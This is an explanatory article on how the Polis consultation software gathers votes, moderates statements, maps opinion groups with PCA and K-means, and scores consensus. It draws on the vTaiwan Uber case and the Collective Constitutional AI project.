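# How Polis finds opinion groups and consensus statements

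## Statements, votes and no replies

Polis is open-source software for consulting large groups about a question. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software uses only the votes to sort participants into opinion groups and pick out statements that all the groups tend to support. A team in the United States began building it in 2012, and governments, political movements, journalists and researchers have used it. The nonprofit Computational Democracy Project now maintains it.

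The makers of Polis wanted to combine the openness of an online forum with the scale of an opinion poll. Anyone can raise a point on a forum, but someone has to moderate the discussion and everyone has to read it. vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on new regulations that volunteers built with Taiwan's government, began on an ordinary forum. Barry (2016), in *vTaiwan*, describes three volunteers moderating it full time, for consultations that drew tens of people on average in a country of 23 million. A poll can handle any number of people, but they can answer only the questions the pollsters thought of.

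*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the makers' own account of the method, places it between the survey and the focus group, because participants supply the content and their votes form a table that a computer can analyse. The paper classes Polis as a "wiki survey", Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy's term for a survey that its respondents help to write. Such a survey is "greedy", meaning that it accepts as many votes as each person cares to give, whether three or several hundred. It is also collaborative, because participants decide what the survey is about by writing statements, and adaptive, because earlier votes affect which statement the next person sees.

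### Taking part

The convener, the person or body running the consultation, sets up a conversation by writing a short description of the question, choosing a few settings and adding some seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Small and colleagues recommend broad questions. "What problems are you facing?" can work among employees who know the context, while a leading question such as "Should we ban all guns?" leaves participants too little to explore in their statements.

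A participant who opens the link sees one statement on a card, with three buttons and a count of the statements remaining. Another card appears after each vote, and participants can stop before voting on every statement. They can also submit a new statement of up to 140 characters in a box below the card. It should express one idea and make sense by itself. Polis automatically records its author as agreeing with it. Participants can also watch a map of the opinion groups change if the convener has turned it on.

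Under strict moderation, other participants see a new statement only after the convener approves it. Under permissive moderation, they can see it immediately, and the convener can withdraw it later. Strict moderation is the default, according to the Computational Democracy Project's guide *Moderation*. The guide advises conveners to reject nonsense, duplicates and statements containing two ideas, because a vote on a double statement does not show which idea the voter meant. The convener can split such a statement and enter each idea as a separate seed statement. Polis does not notify the author of any of these decisions.

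*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) provides the broadest record of how people behave on this screen. Lodewijk Gelauff searched the web for traces of Polis conversations and downloaded the vote records that conveners had left open for 271 of them. For the main analysis, Gelauff dropped 94 conversations with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period, and eight more because of doubts about the votes or the data. That left 119 conversations with almost 6.9 million votes, cast between 2015 and 2026.

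This collection is large, but it is not a random sample. It includes only conversations whose conveners published their data where it could be found, and one Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of the 119. Nobody assigned settings to conveners at random either, so a difference between two kinds of conversation may come from the topic or the participants rather than the settings. The exported files record each statement's final status but not when it was decided, so Gelauff had to infer the time from when votes on the statement started and stopped.

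Subject to those limits, most visits were brief. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and only 8.5% came back for a second. About one in six wrote a statement. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations that had few, but on only 15% where new ones kept being added, although the number of votes was similar (33 and 27 respectively). Most people in a large open conversation therefore see only a small part of what the others have written.

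### Why there is no reply button

The makers of Polis deliberately left out comment threads. An insult on a forum can draw a long string of angry replies, but on Polis people can only vote on it and move on to the next statement. Suppose someone writes "Dogs are more loyal" in a conversation about whether cats or dogs make better pets. A cat owner can press disagree, but to explain why, they have to write a statement that a stranger could understand without having seen the first one. "Loyalty varies more from dog to dog than people admit" works, but "Nonsense, mine ran away" only makes sense as a reply.

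Polis's makers write in the Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* that structured replies eliminate trolling by direct reply, which is true almost by definition. Audrey Tang, a founder of vTaiwan who later became Taiwan's digital minister, makes the broader claim that without reply and retweet buttons there is "no room for trolls to grow". Small and colleagues also credit Polis with discouraging trolls, but they report no comparison with threaded discussion and no count of abusive statements.

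The evidence comes mostly from experience before and after adopting Polis. Barry reports that after vTaiwan moved from its forum to Polis, participation rose a hundredfold and the process no longer needed volunteer moderators while the public was setting the agenda. But the Polis consultations also recruited through Facebook advertisements and covered different subjects, so the missing reply button cannot explain the whole change. Tang has said, without giving data, that the same conversation held on Facebook would dwell on disagreements. *Boosting, not replacing* (Frenkiel and Delorme, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It describes an assembly of 450 students near Paris that used Polis together with Decidim, a platform with comments and amendments. However, the assembly met in class time and used the two platforms as complements, and the study did not set out to compare them. The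 narrow claim holds, since people cannot start a quarrel on Polis if nobody can reply. The wider claim that people behave better on Polis is plausible, but none of these works tests it.

The lack of replies also prevents much of ordinary discussion. A participant cannot ask what a statement means, hear the reason behind a vote, or work with the statement's author on better wording. At a workshop on vTaiwan, Yun-Chen found that people who had chosen "unsure" mainly thought the statement lacked context, had the wrong scope or needed more information. Polis records all of these reasons as the same "pass" vote. Participants can submit a reworded version, but as Yun-Chen points out, it isn't linked to the original, so its votes start from zero.

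The design also doesn't prevent one person from voting many times. In the basic set-up a "participant" is a browser cookie, as Gelauff notes, so someone who clears it counts as a new participant. Agora, which makes a related platform, warns in *What we think about Polis* that people could use several devices or disguised connections to create false identities. Polis's makers acknowledge in the Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* that there are several ways to cheat, which they decline to list, but say many would be trivial to detect in the data. Conveners can require a social media login or send each person a unique link, but the Computational Democracy Project's *Configuration Scenarios* says that with unique links someone has to merge duplicate records afterwards.

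### Uber in Taiwan, 2015

Polis became known through a conversation about UberX, the Uber service whose drivers had no professional licences. In 2014, students occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days over a trade deal with Beijing. That December, a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to a gathering of the civic-technology community g0v and asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. The result was vTaiwan, and Uber was its twelfth topic.

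The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers through their own networks and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of both sexes in a range of regions. They asked whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. Moats and Tseng point out in *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the conversation's daily records, that this question invites a yes or a no, and so may have encouraged two camps from the start. It is also close to the kind of question that Polis's makers now advise against. The organisers entered their first seed statements on 30 June, and official voting ran from 15 July to mid-August.

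Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and that 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. Moderators removed statements they found unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the analysis excluded anyone who cast fewer than seven votes. That left 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

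The software initially sorted participants into four opinion groups, but by the third day there were two, which Small and colleagues describe as pro-Uber and anti-Uber. The anti-Uber group complained of unfair competition, weak enforcement and danger to passengers. The pro-Uber group preferred Uber's service to ordinary taxis, thought its drivers were safer and considered it regulated enough already. Large majorities in both groups agreed that drivers should carry liability insurance for their passengers, that regulation should be fair and protect no vested interest, that ride-sharing could create flexible work, and that taxis varied too much in quality. Agreement depended a good deal on wording, as anti-Uber participants tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve.

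Moats and Tseng doubt that "anti-Uber" is the right name. Many people in that group voted for statements praising Uber's low prices and flexible jobs but opposed legalising the company as it then operated. Moats and Tseng also found signs that people were answering one another, although Polis is designed to prevent dialogue. Praise for Uber's prices drew a complaint that its fares were opaque, and more praise followed. Each statement still stood alone, as the makers intended, so nobody reading a single card could tell what it was answering.

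The votes did not make policy by themselves. Ministers responded to the points of agreement on a broadcast, and officials and g0v volunteers then jointly ran meetings with the parties. Tang recalls putting the demands to each side in turn and marking progress on a whiteboard. Uber agreed to supply its insurance terms, the taxi fleets offered a new class of taxi to compete with Uber if the government freed up pricing, and the transport minister accepted. According to Barry, the government pledged four changes:

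- Taxis would no longer have to be yellow.
- High-end taxis booked by app could operate freely, provided they did not undercut metered fares.
- Booking apps would have to show the car's and driver's identification, an estimated fare and customer ratings.
- Operators would report each ride to the finance ministry for tax.

The transport ministry later revised several clauses of its regulations, Moats and Tseng report. The conversation had found rules that most voters could accept, but it could not make Uber follow them. Tang said afterwards that UberX had not yet met its promises on tax, registration and insurance, and it stayed illegal in the meantime. In November 2016, more than a year after the vote, Uber was appealing to President Tsai Ing-wen to let the people decide whether it could stay (Toh, 2016, *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay*). *Questions about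 Uber*, a list on a Taiwanese government forum, noted that taxi drivers were still protesting and asked whether the process had reached a consensus that satisfied them. Some taxi companies eventually partnered with Uber, and Tang describes passengers hailing their cars through the Uber app.

### How much moderators still do

Barry's remark that vTaiwan no longer needed its volunteer moderators seems inconsistent with the Uber records. Half of the statements disappeared before the final analysis. On the second day, moderators deleted four long posts, most of which attacked the government for tolerating an illegal business. Moats and Tseng suspect that these were replaced by a shorter version from the organisers' account, which said that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens need not give their opinions. It received more negative votes than any other statement in the conversation.

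Moats and Tseng's appendix lists the author of each statement. Comparing its wording with the lists in Small and colleagues shows that at least eight of the ten statements that best distinguished the anti-Uber group came from the organisers' account. Some were the organisers' own, and others were shortened versions of posts they had deleted. Participants wrote at least nine of the fifteen statements with the widest agreement. But the demand for passenger insurance, which Small and colleagues present as an example of consensus emerging from the conversation, closely matches seed statements that the organisers had written about two weeks before official voting began.

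The appendix also contains an example of what moderators remove. On 27 July, the same sentence praising Uber's convenient and high-quality service was submitted four times in about five minutes, three times under one participant number and once under another. Moderators deleted all four. One person could have used two identities, or two people could have shared a text, but the records don't show which.

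Conveners' influence is just as clear across Gelauff's 119 conversations. The median convener wrote 23 seeds, and 61% of conveners added more statements after voting had begun. Of these late additions, 9.8% were near-duplicates of earlier participant statements and 0.2% were near-duplicates of later ones, as would be expected if conveners were rewording what participants had sent in. Participants disagreed in 29.4% of their votes on opening seeds, compared with 17.0% of their votes on one another's statements. Conveners may be seeding controversy on purpose, or participants may be writing statements that are easy to agree with, but which explanation is right cannot be determined from Gelauff's data.

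Fifty-nine of the 119 conversations ran under strict moderation. The share was lower in the wider collection, at 95 of the 255 conversations with a known setting. Strict moderation is the default, so some conveners may have just left it on. Conveners can reject statements under either setting, so counting only the strict conversations understates how much conveners moderate. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify, participants submitted about 37,000 statements and conveners rejected 45% of them, though a few very large conversations raise that figure. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations where participants could get through all the statements and 30% where they could not.

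Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements, each of which had drawn at least ten votes from other people before removal, with statements in the same conversation that had as many votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement. Most of that difference was in passes, which were 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was 2.6 points higher (95% interval −1.0 to 6.4), so the data are compatible with no difference in disagreement. This fits moderators mostly removing confusing or irrelevant statements, as the guide tells them to, and gives little sign that they suppress unpopular opinions. The comparison reveals less about trolling, because it leaves out statements removed before ten people had voted on them, such as an insult that a convener deleted within minutes or never let through under strict moderation.

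## From a sparse table of votes to opinion groups

Polis derives everything it reports about opinion from the vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Small and colleagues note that because the software uses only the votes, it worked in Traditional Chinese without changes, and the same calculation could handle votes on pictures or sound clips.

### Filling the gaps

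An agree vote enters the table as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Polis sets a whole column to zero if the convener has rejected the statement or, under strict moderation, has not yet approved it. It does the same with meta-statements, which record facts about participants, such as "I currently own a cat", so votes on them don't directly affect where someone appears on the map. Gelauff warns that the database stores agree as −1 and the exported files reverse the sign, so anyone repeating the calculation should check the signs first.

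Many cells stay blank. In conversations that keep accepting new statements, the median participant votes on only 15% of the available statements, so a typical row is about 85% blank. Statements that arrive after the participant leaves make the row emptier. The last statements to arrive have the emptiest columns. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* suggests that conveners stop accepting statements before voting ends, for instance after the first of two weeks. Every statement is then open for voting for at least a week, but people who arrive in the second week cannot add statements.

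The next step needs a complete table, so Polis fills each blank with the statement's mean vote. Suppose ten people have voted on a statement, with six agreeing, two disagreeing and two passing. The mean is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, so everyone who has not voted on it gets +0.4. Polis then centres the column by subtracting the mean from every cell. An agree becomes +0.6, a pass −0.4, a disagree −1.4 and a filled blank 0. So passing on a popular statement moves a participant in the same direction as disagreeing, though less far, even if they passed only because the wording was unclear.

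Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that filling the blanks attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. Centring limits the harm because a filled blank becomes zero and pushes nobody to either side. But the zeros pull people with few votes towards the middle of the map and weaken the influence of statements with few votes. If only 10 of 1,000 participants have voted on a statement, 990 cells in its column are zero after centring, so the statement hardly affects the map even if those ten people split evenly. Small and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct for this.

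### Votes that nobody cast

Polis assumes that people agree with what they write, so it automatically records an agree vote for a statement's author, who never gets the chance to vote otherwise. But someone might submit a view they have heard from others just to see how people vote on it.

Gelauff tested the assumption by predicting how authors would have voted on their own statements, based on each author's earlier votes and other participants' votes on both the earlier statements and the new one. If people who supported the same earlier statements as the author mostly rejected the new one, Gelauff predicted that the author would disagree with it. Each pair of statements needed at least ten voters in common, which left 6,980 of 14,105 participant statements with a usable score. Authors were predicted to disagree with 1,289 of these, or 18.5%.

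That does not make 18.5% of the automatic votes wrong, because people can hold unusual combinations of views. Authors' earlier votes also fitted their own statements slightly better than they fitted the next statement each author voted on. The average difference in the prediction score was 0.078 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.107), which gives the assumption some support. A wrong automatic vote has little effect on a statement with hundreds of votes, but more on a new one. It also moves the author towards the people who agree with the statement.

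### Who gets a place in a group

Polis leaves participants with fewer than seven votes out of the opinion groups, because they would clump together near the centre of the map. Small and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and the Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls it a "magic number" and says it is sometimes stricter. The rule can exclude many people. In Gelauff's data, a quarter of the participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few came back for another.

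If a conversation has fewer than seven statements, voting on all of them is enough, and Polis also relaxes the rule for very small conversations. *IGNORE -- crash from spr*, a description of code changes by the Polis developer jucor (2026), explains that votes on statements that moderators later reject still count towards the seven. Someone with eight votes, three of them on rejected statements, therefore stays in although only five votes affect their position. It also explains that Polis applies the rule repeatedly as the conversation grows and keeps anyone who has once qualified. Someone who votes on all five statements available on the first morning therefore stays in when there are 200. In jucor's tests, the repeated checks added only one or two participants compared with a single check at the end.

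### Drawing the map

With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Polis uses these two directions as the axes of a flat map.

In a small example, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev vote on three statements: (1) "Dogs make better pets than cats", (2) "Cats make better pets than dogs" and (3) "Pets need regular check-ups". The three columns of votes have means of 0, 0 and +1.

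| Participants | Votes | After centring | Position on first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | +1, −1, +1 | +1, −1, 0 | +1.41 |
| Chloe and Dev | −1, +1, +1 | −1, +1, 0 | −1.41 |

The first component gives the statements weights of 0.707, −0.707 and 0. Multiplying Ana's centred votes by these weights and adding the results gives 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.41. Everyone agrees with the third statement, so its column contains only zeros after centring and has no effect on the map. The map therefore shows only what people disagree about. Someone who hasn't voted gets the three column means, which centring turns into zeros, so they land exactly at the centre.

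Polis finds the weights by power iteration. It starts with guessed weights and uses them to score every participant. It then multiplies each participant's centred votes by their score, adds up the rows and rescales the total to get new weights. It repeats this until the weights settle. Starting from weights of 1, 0 and 1, Ana and Ben score +1 while Chloe and Dev score −1. The rows then add up to 4, −4 and 0, which rescale to 0.707, −0.707 and 0. One round is enough here because the four people disagree along only one line. Real conversations take more rounds, but Polis can update the map quickly when new votes arrive because it starts from the previous weights.

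All four participants sit at zero on the second axis because the first captures every difference between them. With real votes, one axis doesn't capture everything. In the Uber conversation, the first axis captured 22% of the variation and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of it. Two people who appear close together on the map may still disagree about a lot.

Grossi points out that PCA was not designed for binary data such as agree and disagree votes. It works with squared straight-line distances, which suit measurements like height. With votes, it treats the step from disagree to pass as equal to the step from pass to agree, whatever people mean by passing. Grossi gives no example of a map that misled anyone, but asks whether minimising these distances has any democratic justification.

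Small and colleagues describe PCA as a common method for exploring data and say they hope to try more principled ways of handling missing votes. They also compare Polis with DW-NOMINATE, which political scientists use to map legislators from their recorded votes. That comparison partly supports Grossi, because DW-NOMINATE is designed for yes-or-no votes.

### Correcting for missing votes

People who vote on few statements end up too close to the centre because many of their cells are zero. Polis corrects this by multiplying each participant's position by √(C/C<sub>p</sub>), where C is the number of statements and C<sub>p</sub> is the number the participant has voted on. For someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements, the factor is √(100/25) = 2, so Polis doubles their distance from the centre.

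Suppose Eva agrees that dogs make better pets and leaves before seeing the other two statements. If we ignore the minimum number of votes and place her on the map already drawn from the other four people's votes, she starts at 0.71, half as far out as Ana and Ben. The correction multiplies this by √3, which moves her to 1.22, close to their 1.41. Without the square root, the factor would be 3, and her single vote would put her at 2.12, well beyond them. Small and colleagues added the square root after tests suggested that the plain ratio moved people too far early on.

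The correction assumes that a participant who has voted on a quarter of the statements has revealed about a quarter of what separates them from others. Statement routing, the weighted random choice of what to show next, breaks this assumption because it is more likely to show statements with a large effect on the map. If Farid votes like Ana on the first two statements and has not seen the third, he is already at 1.41 before the correction, which multiplies this by √(3/2) and puts him at 1.73. He is then further out than Ana, although they have voted identically on every statement that divides the group. Small and colleagues accept the objection, call their correction "somewhat ad hoc" and suggest taking each statement's weight into account instead.

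They also report a bug that weakened the correction by counting rejected statements as ones the participant had voted on. In a conversation with 200 statements, half of them rejected, a participant who votes on 25 of the remaining 100 should get a factor of √(100/25) = 2. The software would instead count 125 votes out of 200 and use √(200/125) = 1.26. In heavily moderated conversations, it therefore placed participants who had cast few votes nearer the centre than the makers intended. In 2021 they said that a later release would fix the bug.

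### Dividing the map into groups

Polis first sorts the participants on the map into 100 fine clusters, mainly so that it has less data to send when it updates the display. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, which the German left-wing movement Aufstehen ran in 2018, had more than 33,000 participants. Without the clusters, Polis would have to send a point for each of them. Polis then forms the opinion groups from these clusters.

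Both steps use K-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, K. For example, four points might lie on a line at −3, −2, 2 and 3, with K set to 2 and the first two points as starting centres. K-means assigns each point to its nearest centre, so the point at −3 goes to the first centre and the other three go to the second. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points, which gives −3 and 1. The point at −2 is now nearer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres move to −2.5 and 2.5, no other point switches, and the calculation stops.

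To choose K, Polis tries the values from 2 to 5 and compares their silhouette coefficients. For each point, let *a* be its average distance from the other members of its cluster and *b* its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, and the coefficient is the average score over all points. A value near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. For the point at −3, *a* is 1 and *b* is 5.5, so the score is 4.5/5.5 = 0.82. The average over all four points is 0.80. Splitting −3 and −2 into separate clusters lowers the average to 0.39, because a point alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. Polis would therefore choose two groups.

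Polis allows fewer groups in small conversations. According to Gelauff, the code sets the maximum at two plus one for every 12 fine clusters, up to five, so a conversation needs at least 36 fine clusters before Polis can report five groups.

The best K can change from one update to the next, especially early on. To keep the display steady, Polis adopts a new K only once it has been the best for four updates in a row. Suppose the best K has been 2 for a long time, and the next values are 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Polis reports two groups until the last of these updates, when it switches to three.

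### Always at least two groups

The silhouette coefficient has no value for a single cluster, because there is no other cluster to compare it with. Polis starts its search at two clusters, so it looks for a division even if there isn't one. Suppose four people are evenly spaced at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two clusters score 0.47 and three score 0.13, so Polis would report two groups, just as it did for the clearly separated points that scored 0.80. The number of groups is the same in both cases, but the coefficient would help a reader tell them apart.

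This matters because, as Gelauff notes, press reports and research papers often lead with the number of groups. Polis reported two groups in 74.6% of the conversations for which Gelauff had a figure. Some of those conversations may really have had two camps, but others may have had one broad range of opinion that the software split in two.

Gelauff then recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, using the same limits on K but not the results of earlier updates.

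| Opinion groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The two calculations gave the same number in 70 of the 112 conversations where a comparison was possible. The recomputed number was higher in 33 and lower in nine. More than a third of these conversations would therefore have had a different headline result if Polis had analysed all the votes afresh at the end, though Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better.

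Gelauff also could not recover which participants belonged to which group. Each update starts from the map axes, cluster centres and count of winning Ks left by the previous one, but the exported files contain only the final state. The same votes could therefore produce different groups if they arrived in a different order. Random starting values are not the main reason for the failure. When Gelauff repeated the calculation six times for each of 180 conversations with different random starts, the results were identical in 97.8% of cases.

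### The case for K-means and the alternatives

Grossi objects that K-means can represent some participants poorly. The method minimises the total squared distance between participants and the centres of their groups, which can still leave some individuals far from their group's centre. Grossi points to "fair clustering" methods designed to represent these people better.

Polis's makers, the Computational Democracy Project, reply in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to find groups. They concede that K-means is very old and can find only a limited range of patterns, but value it because it is relatively predictable and easy to interpret. They are testing other methods for use after a conversation, but say they are unlikely to add one to the live system without carefully weighing the trade-offs. Their defence is reasonable for a single run of K-means on a finished table, as Gelauff's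 repeated runs confirm. It is weaker for the live system, where nobody can work out the reported groups from the final votes alone. Gelauff advises conveners to clean their data and run their own analysis after voting ends.

Other developers have made that easier with Red Dwarf, an open-source Python library that reproduces the Polis calculation from raw votes. It was first released in March 2025, according to its *Changelog*. It now computes the opinion groups for Agora and for Voxit, Finland's national platform. According to Gelauff, the Brazilian project Pentano had already rebuilt the calculation in 2017.

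Matching Polis's results exactly still requires some information from Polis. Red Dwarf's *API Reference* describes an option that chooses starting centres as Polis does, by taking the first distinct points in the data. The developers also added a way to start from cluster centres that Polis has already calculated, which makes up for the missing history if the live results are available. They also had to allow for mirror images, because PCA does not determine which end of an axis is left and which is right.

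Red Dwarf can also replace parts of the method. PaCMAP and LocalMAP are designed to keep similar participants close together on the map, without requiring straight axes. HDBSCAN finds dense patches of points instead of a fixed number of clusters, and it can leave people who don't fit any group unassigned. A convener can run several of these methods on the same votes to check whether similar groups appear each time.

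## How Polis scores statements and chooses the next one to show

Polis uses the opinion groups to score every statement in two ways. It uses one score to find statements that set a group apart from everyone else, and the other to find statements that all the groups tend to support. Both scores depend on an estimate of how likely people are to agree with a statement.

### The smoothed agreement rate

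Dividing agrees by votes is the obvious estimate, but it goes wrong when there are few votes. A statement with a single vote, an agree, would score 100% and beat one with 95 agrees out of 100. A statement without votes would have no rate at all, because the calculation would mean dividing by zero. Polis therefore adds 1 to the agrees and 2 to the votes:

agreement rate = (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

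The statement with one vote now gets 2/3, or 0.67, and the one with 100 votes gets 96/102, or 0.94. A statement nobody has voted on gets 1/2, or 0.5. The formula works as if every statement started with two imaginary votes, one of them an agree, whose influence shrinks as real votes arrive. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* calls the added numbers a "naive prior", a starting guess that uses no information about the statement.

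Polis counts passes as votes when it calculates a statement's agreement rate, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments*. A statement with six agrees, two disagrees and two passes has a rate of 7/12, or 0.58. Without the passes, the rate would be 7/10, or 0.70. A pass therefore lowers the rate as much as a disagree, even when the person passed because the wording was unclear. People who never saw the statement don't affect its rate.

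Polis uses the same formula for the rates of disagreement and passing. Before anyone votes, all three rates are one half and add up to 1.5, so they are not consistent probabilities. Adding 3 to the number of votes instead of 2 would fix that, since there are three possible answers, but the difference is small after a few dozen votes.

### What sets a group apart

A statement's representativeness for a group is the agreement rate inside the group divided by the rate among everyone else. Suppose 45 of 50 voters in a group agree with a statement, and 20 of 100 voters outside it do. With 1 added to each agree count and 2 to each total, the rates are 46/52 = 0.88 and 21/102 = 0.21, so people in the group are about 4.3 times as likely to agree. Small and colleagues call this ratio of rates a "relative odds ratio", which could mislead anyone repeating the calculation, because the odds ratio for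 the same adjusted counts would be about 30.

The ratio alone doesn't show how many votes it is based on. With a fifth of the votes (9 of 10 inside the group and 4 of 20 outside), it is still 3.7. Polis therefore tests whether the two rates really differ and multiplies the ratio by the test statistic, which grows with the number of votes. The textbook version of the test gives 8.2 for the larger set of votes and 3.6 for the smaller one. The products are about 35 and 13, so the statement with more votes ranks well ahead.

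Polis calculates the same score for disagreement. But when it picks statements to describe a group, it first looks for ones the group is unusually likely to agree with, and uses disagreements only if it finds none. Polis may therefore describe a group by the statements it supports, even when its members mainly share a dislike of other people's proposals.

### Group-informed consensus

To find common ground, Polis gives each statement a group-informed consensus score, which is the agreement rates of all the groups multiplied together.

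| | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 64 of 80 agree (0.79) | 15 of 20 agree (0.73) | 79% | 0.58 |
| Statement B | 78 of 80 agree (0.96) | 2 of 20 agree (0.14) | 80% | 0.13 |

The product puts A far ahead of B because the smaller group rejects B, even though B would be slightly ahead in an ordinary vote. The Computational Democracy Project intends this as a protection against the "tyranny of the majority", because one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if all the other groups support it unanimously.

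The calculation uses each group's rates but not its size, so each person in a smaller group has more influence. If one supporter of A in the smaller group switched to disagree, A's score would fall by 0.036. The same switch in the larger group would lower it by 0.009.

A statement with uneven support can still outrank one that both groups support equally. Agreement rates of 0.98 and 0.60 give a score of 0.59, while rates of 0.75 in both groups give 0.56.

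A minority gets this protection only if the software has recognised it as a group. Statement B had 80 supporters and 20 other voters. If the software had divided the same hundred people into two groups of 50, with 40 supporters in each, both rates would be 41/52, or 0.79. The score would then be 0.62 instead of 0.13, with the same votes. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the groups, and says this is a reason to choose the clustering method carefully.

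A group that has not voted on a statement contributes a factor of 1/2 to the statement's score. If ten people in one group have all agreed with a new statement and nobody in the other has seen it, the score is 11/12 × 1/2 = 0.46. The score can't rise above 0.5 until someone in the second group votes, so good statements submitted late may rank below older ones because fewer people have seen them.

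Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable. Agreement of 0.8 in every group gives a score of 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five. Most scores also fall when the software switches from two groups to three within a conversation, even if nobody has changed their mind. Rankings within one set of groups are still meaningful, but a fixed pass mark such as 0.6 is much harder to reach when there are more groups.

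### Writing principles for a language model

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that seeks public input into AI, used the score to help write rules for a language model. Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides which of two possible answers the model learns to prefer. The Collective Intelligence Project explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it chose the method because the public can understand the written principles and help to write them.

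*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Polis process with 1,002 US adults. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The researchers wrote 21 seed statements and changed Polis so that participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

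Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement. Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, offensive or unintelligible statements, and some that called for behavior that training on principles could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They reworded others to keep them.

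Polis found two opinion groups. Their published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the 1,002 participants. Group-informed consensus scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, so they kept the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. They wanted the two lists to be comparable and to avoid the risk of disrupting a training method built for a list of that length.

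This put the cut-off at 0.723, which was based on the length of Anthropic's list and not on a view about how much agreement is enough. The cut-off was still demanding, because a statement needed agreement rates of about 0.85 in both groups, or a lower rate in one and a higher rate in the other. Since no rate can exceed 1, a statement with a rate below 0.723 in either group could not pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is true in that people in either group who disagreed with a popular principle were outvoted, but the larger group could not impose a principle that the smaller one rejected.

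The researchers then merged overlapping statements by hand and turned each into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 principles beside the company's own 58. About half of the ideas overlap, but the public list puts more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

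Some of the public principles are hard to oppose, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most worthwhile". A score based on agreement favours such statements, whether or not they give a model useful guidance. The 75 principles do not include two of the more contentious seed statements, one that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities and another that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful.

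Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. This is encouraging for the public list as a whole, but it does not test the consensus score, because the researchers did not train a third model on statements chosen by overall support. There was so much agreement in both groups that the two methods might have picked much the same list. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

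### Choosing the next statement

Few participants in a large conversation see every statement, so the order matters. Polis gives each statement a priority, which Small and colleagues define as follows:

priority = [agreement rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × novelty]²

The chance that a statement appears next is its priority divided by the total priority of all statements the participant has not yet voted on. The priorities are the same for every participant, so the software doesn't steer statements towards people who are likely to agree with them.

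The agreement rate favours statements that may become points of consensus. The second term lowers the priority of statements that many people pass on, since these may be unclear or irrelevant. But the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions an ongoing discussion about whether this also penalises experts, whose technical language may lead others to pass.

Extremity measures how much a statement helps to place people on the map. It is the distance from the centre to an imaginary participant who agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. Eva's only vote was to agree that dogs make better pets, and she was 1.22 from the centre after the correction for missing votes, so that statement has an extremity of 1.22. "Pets need regular check-ups", which everyone supported, has an extremity of 0. After the votes of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, the statement about dogs has an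 agreement rate of 0.50, compared with 0.83 for the one about check-ups. Polis is still about 1.8 times as likely to show the statement about dogs, because its higher extremity outweighs its lower agreement rate.

A statement can split participants evenly and still have low extremity if the split has little to do with the map's two axes. A Polis user points out in *Unexpected behavior in beeswarm (consensus vs divisive) visualization* that the results page seems to use extremity to rank statements as "divisive", while its explanation suggests the ranking reflects how evenly people voted.

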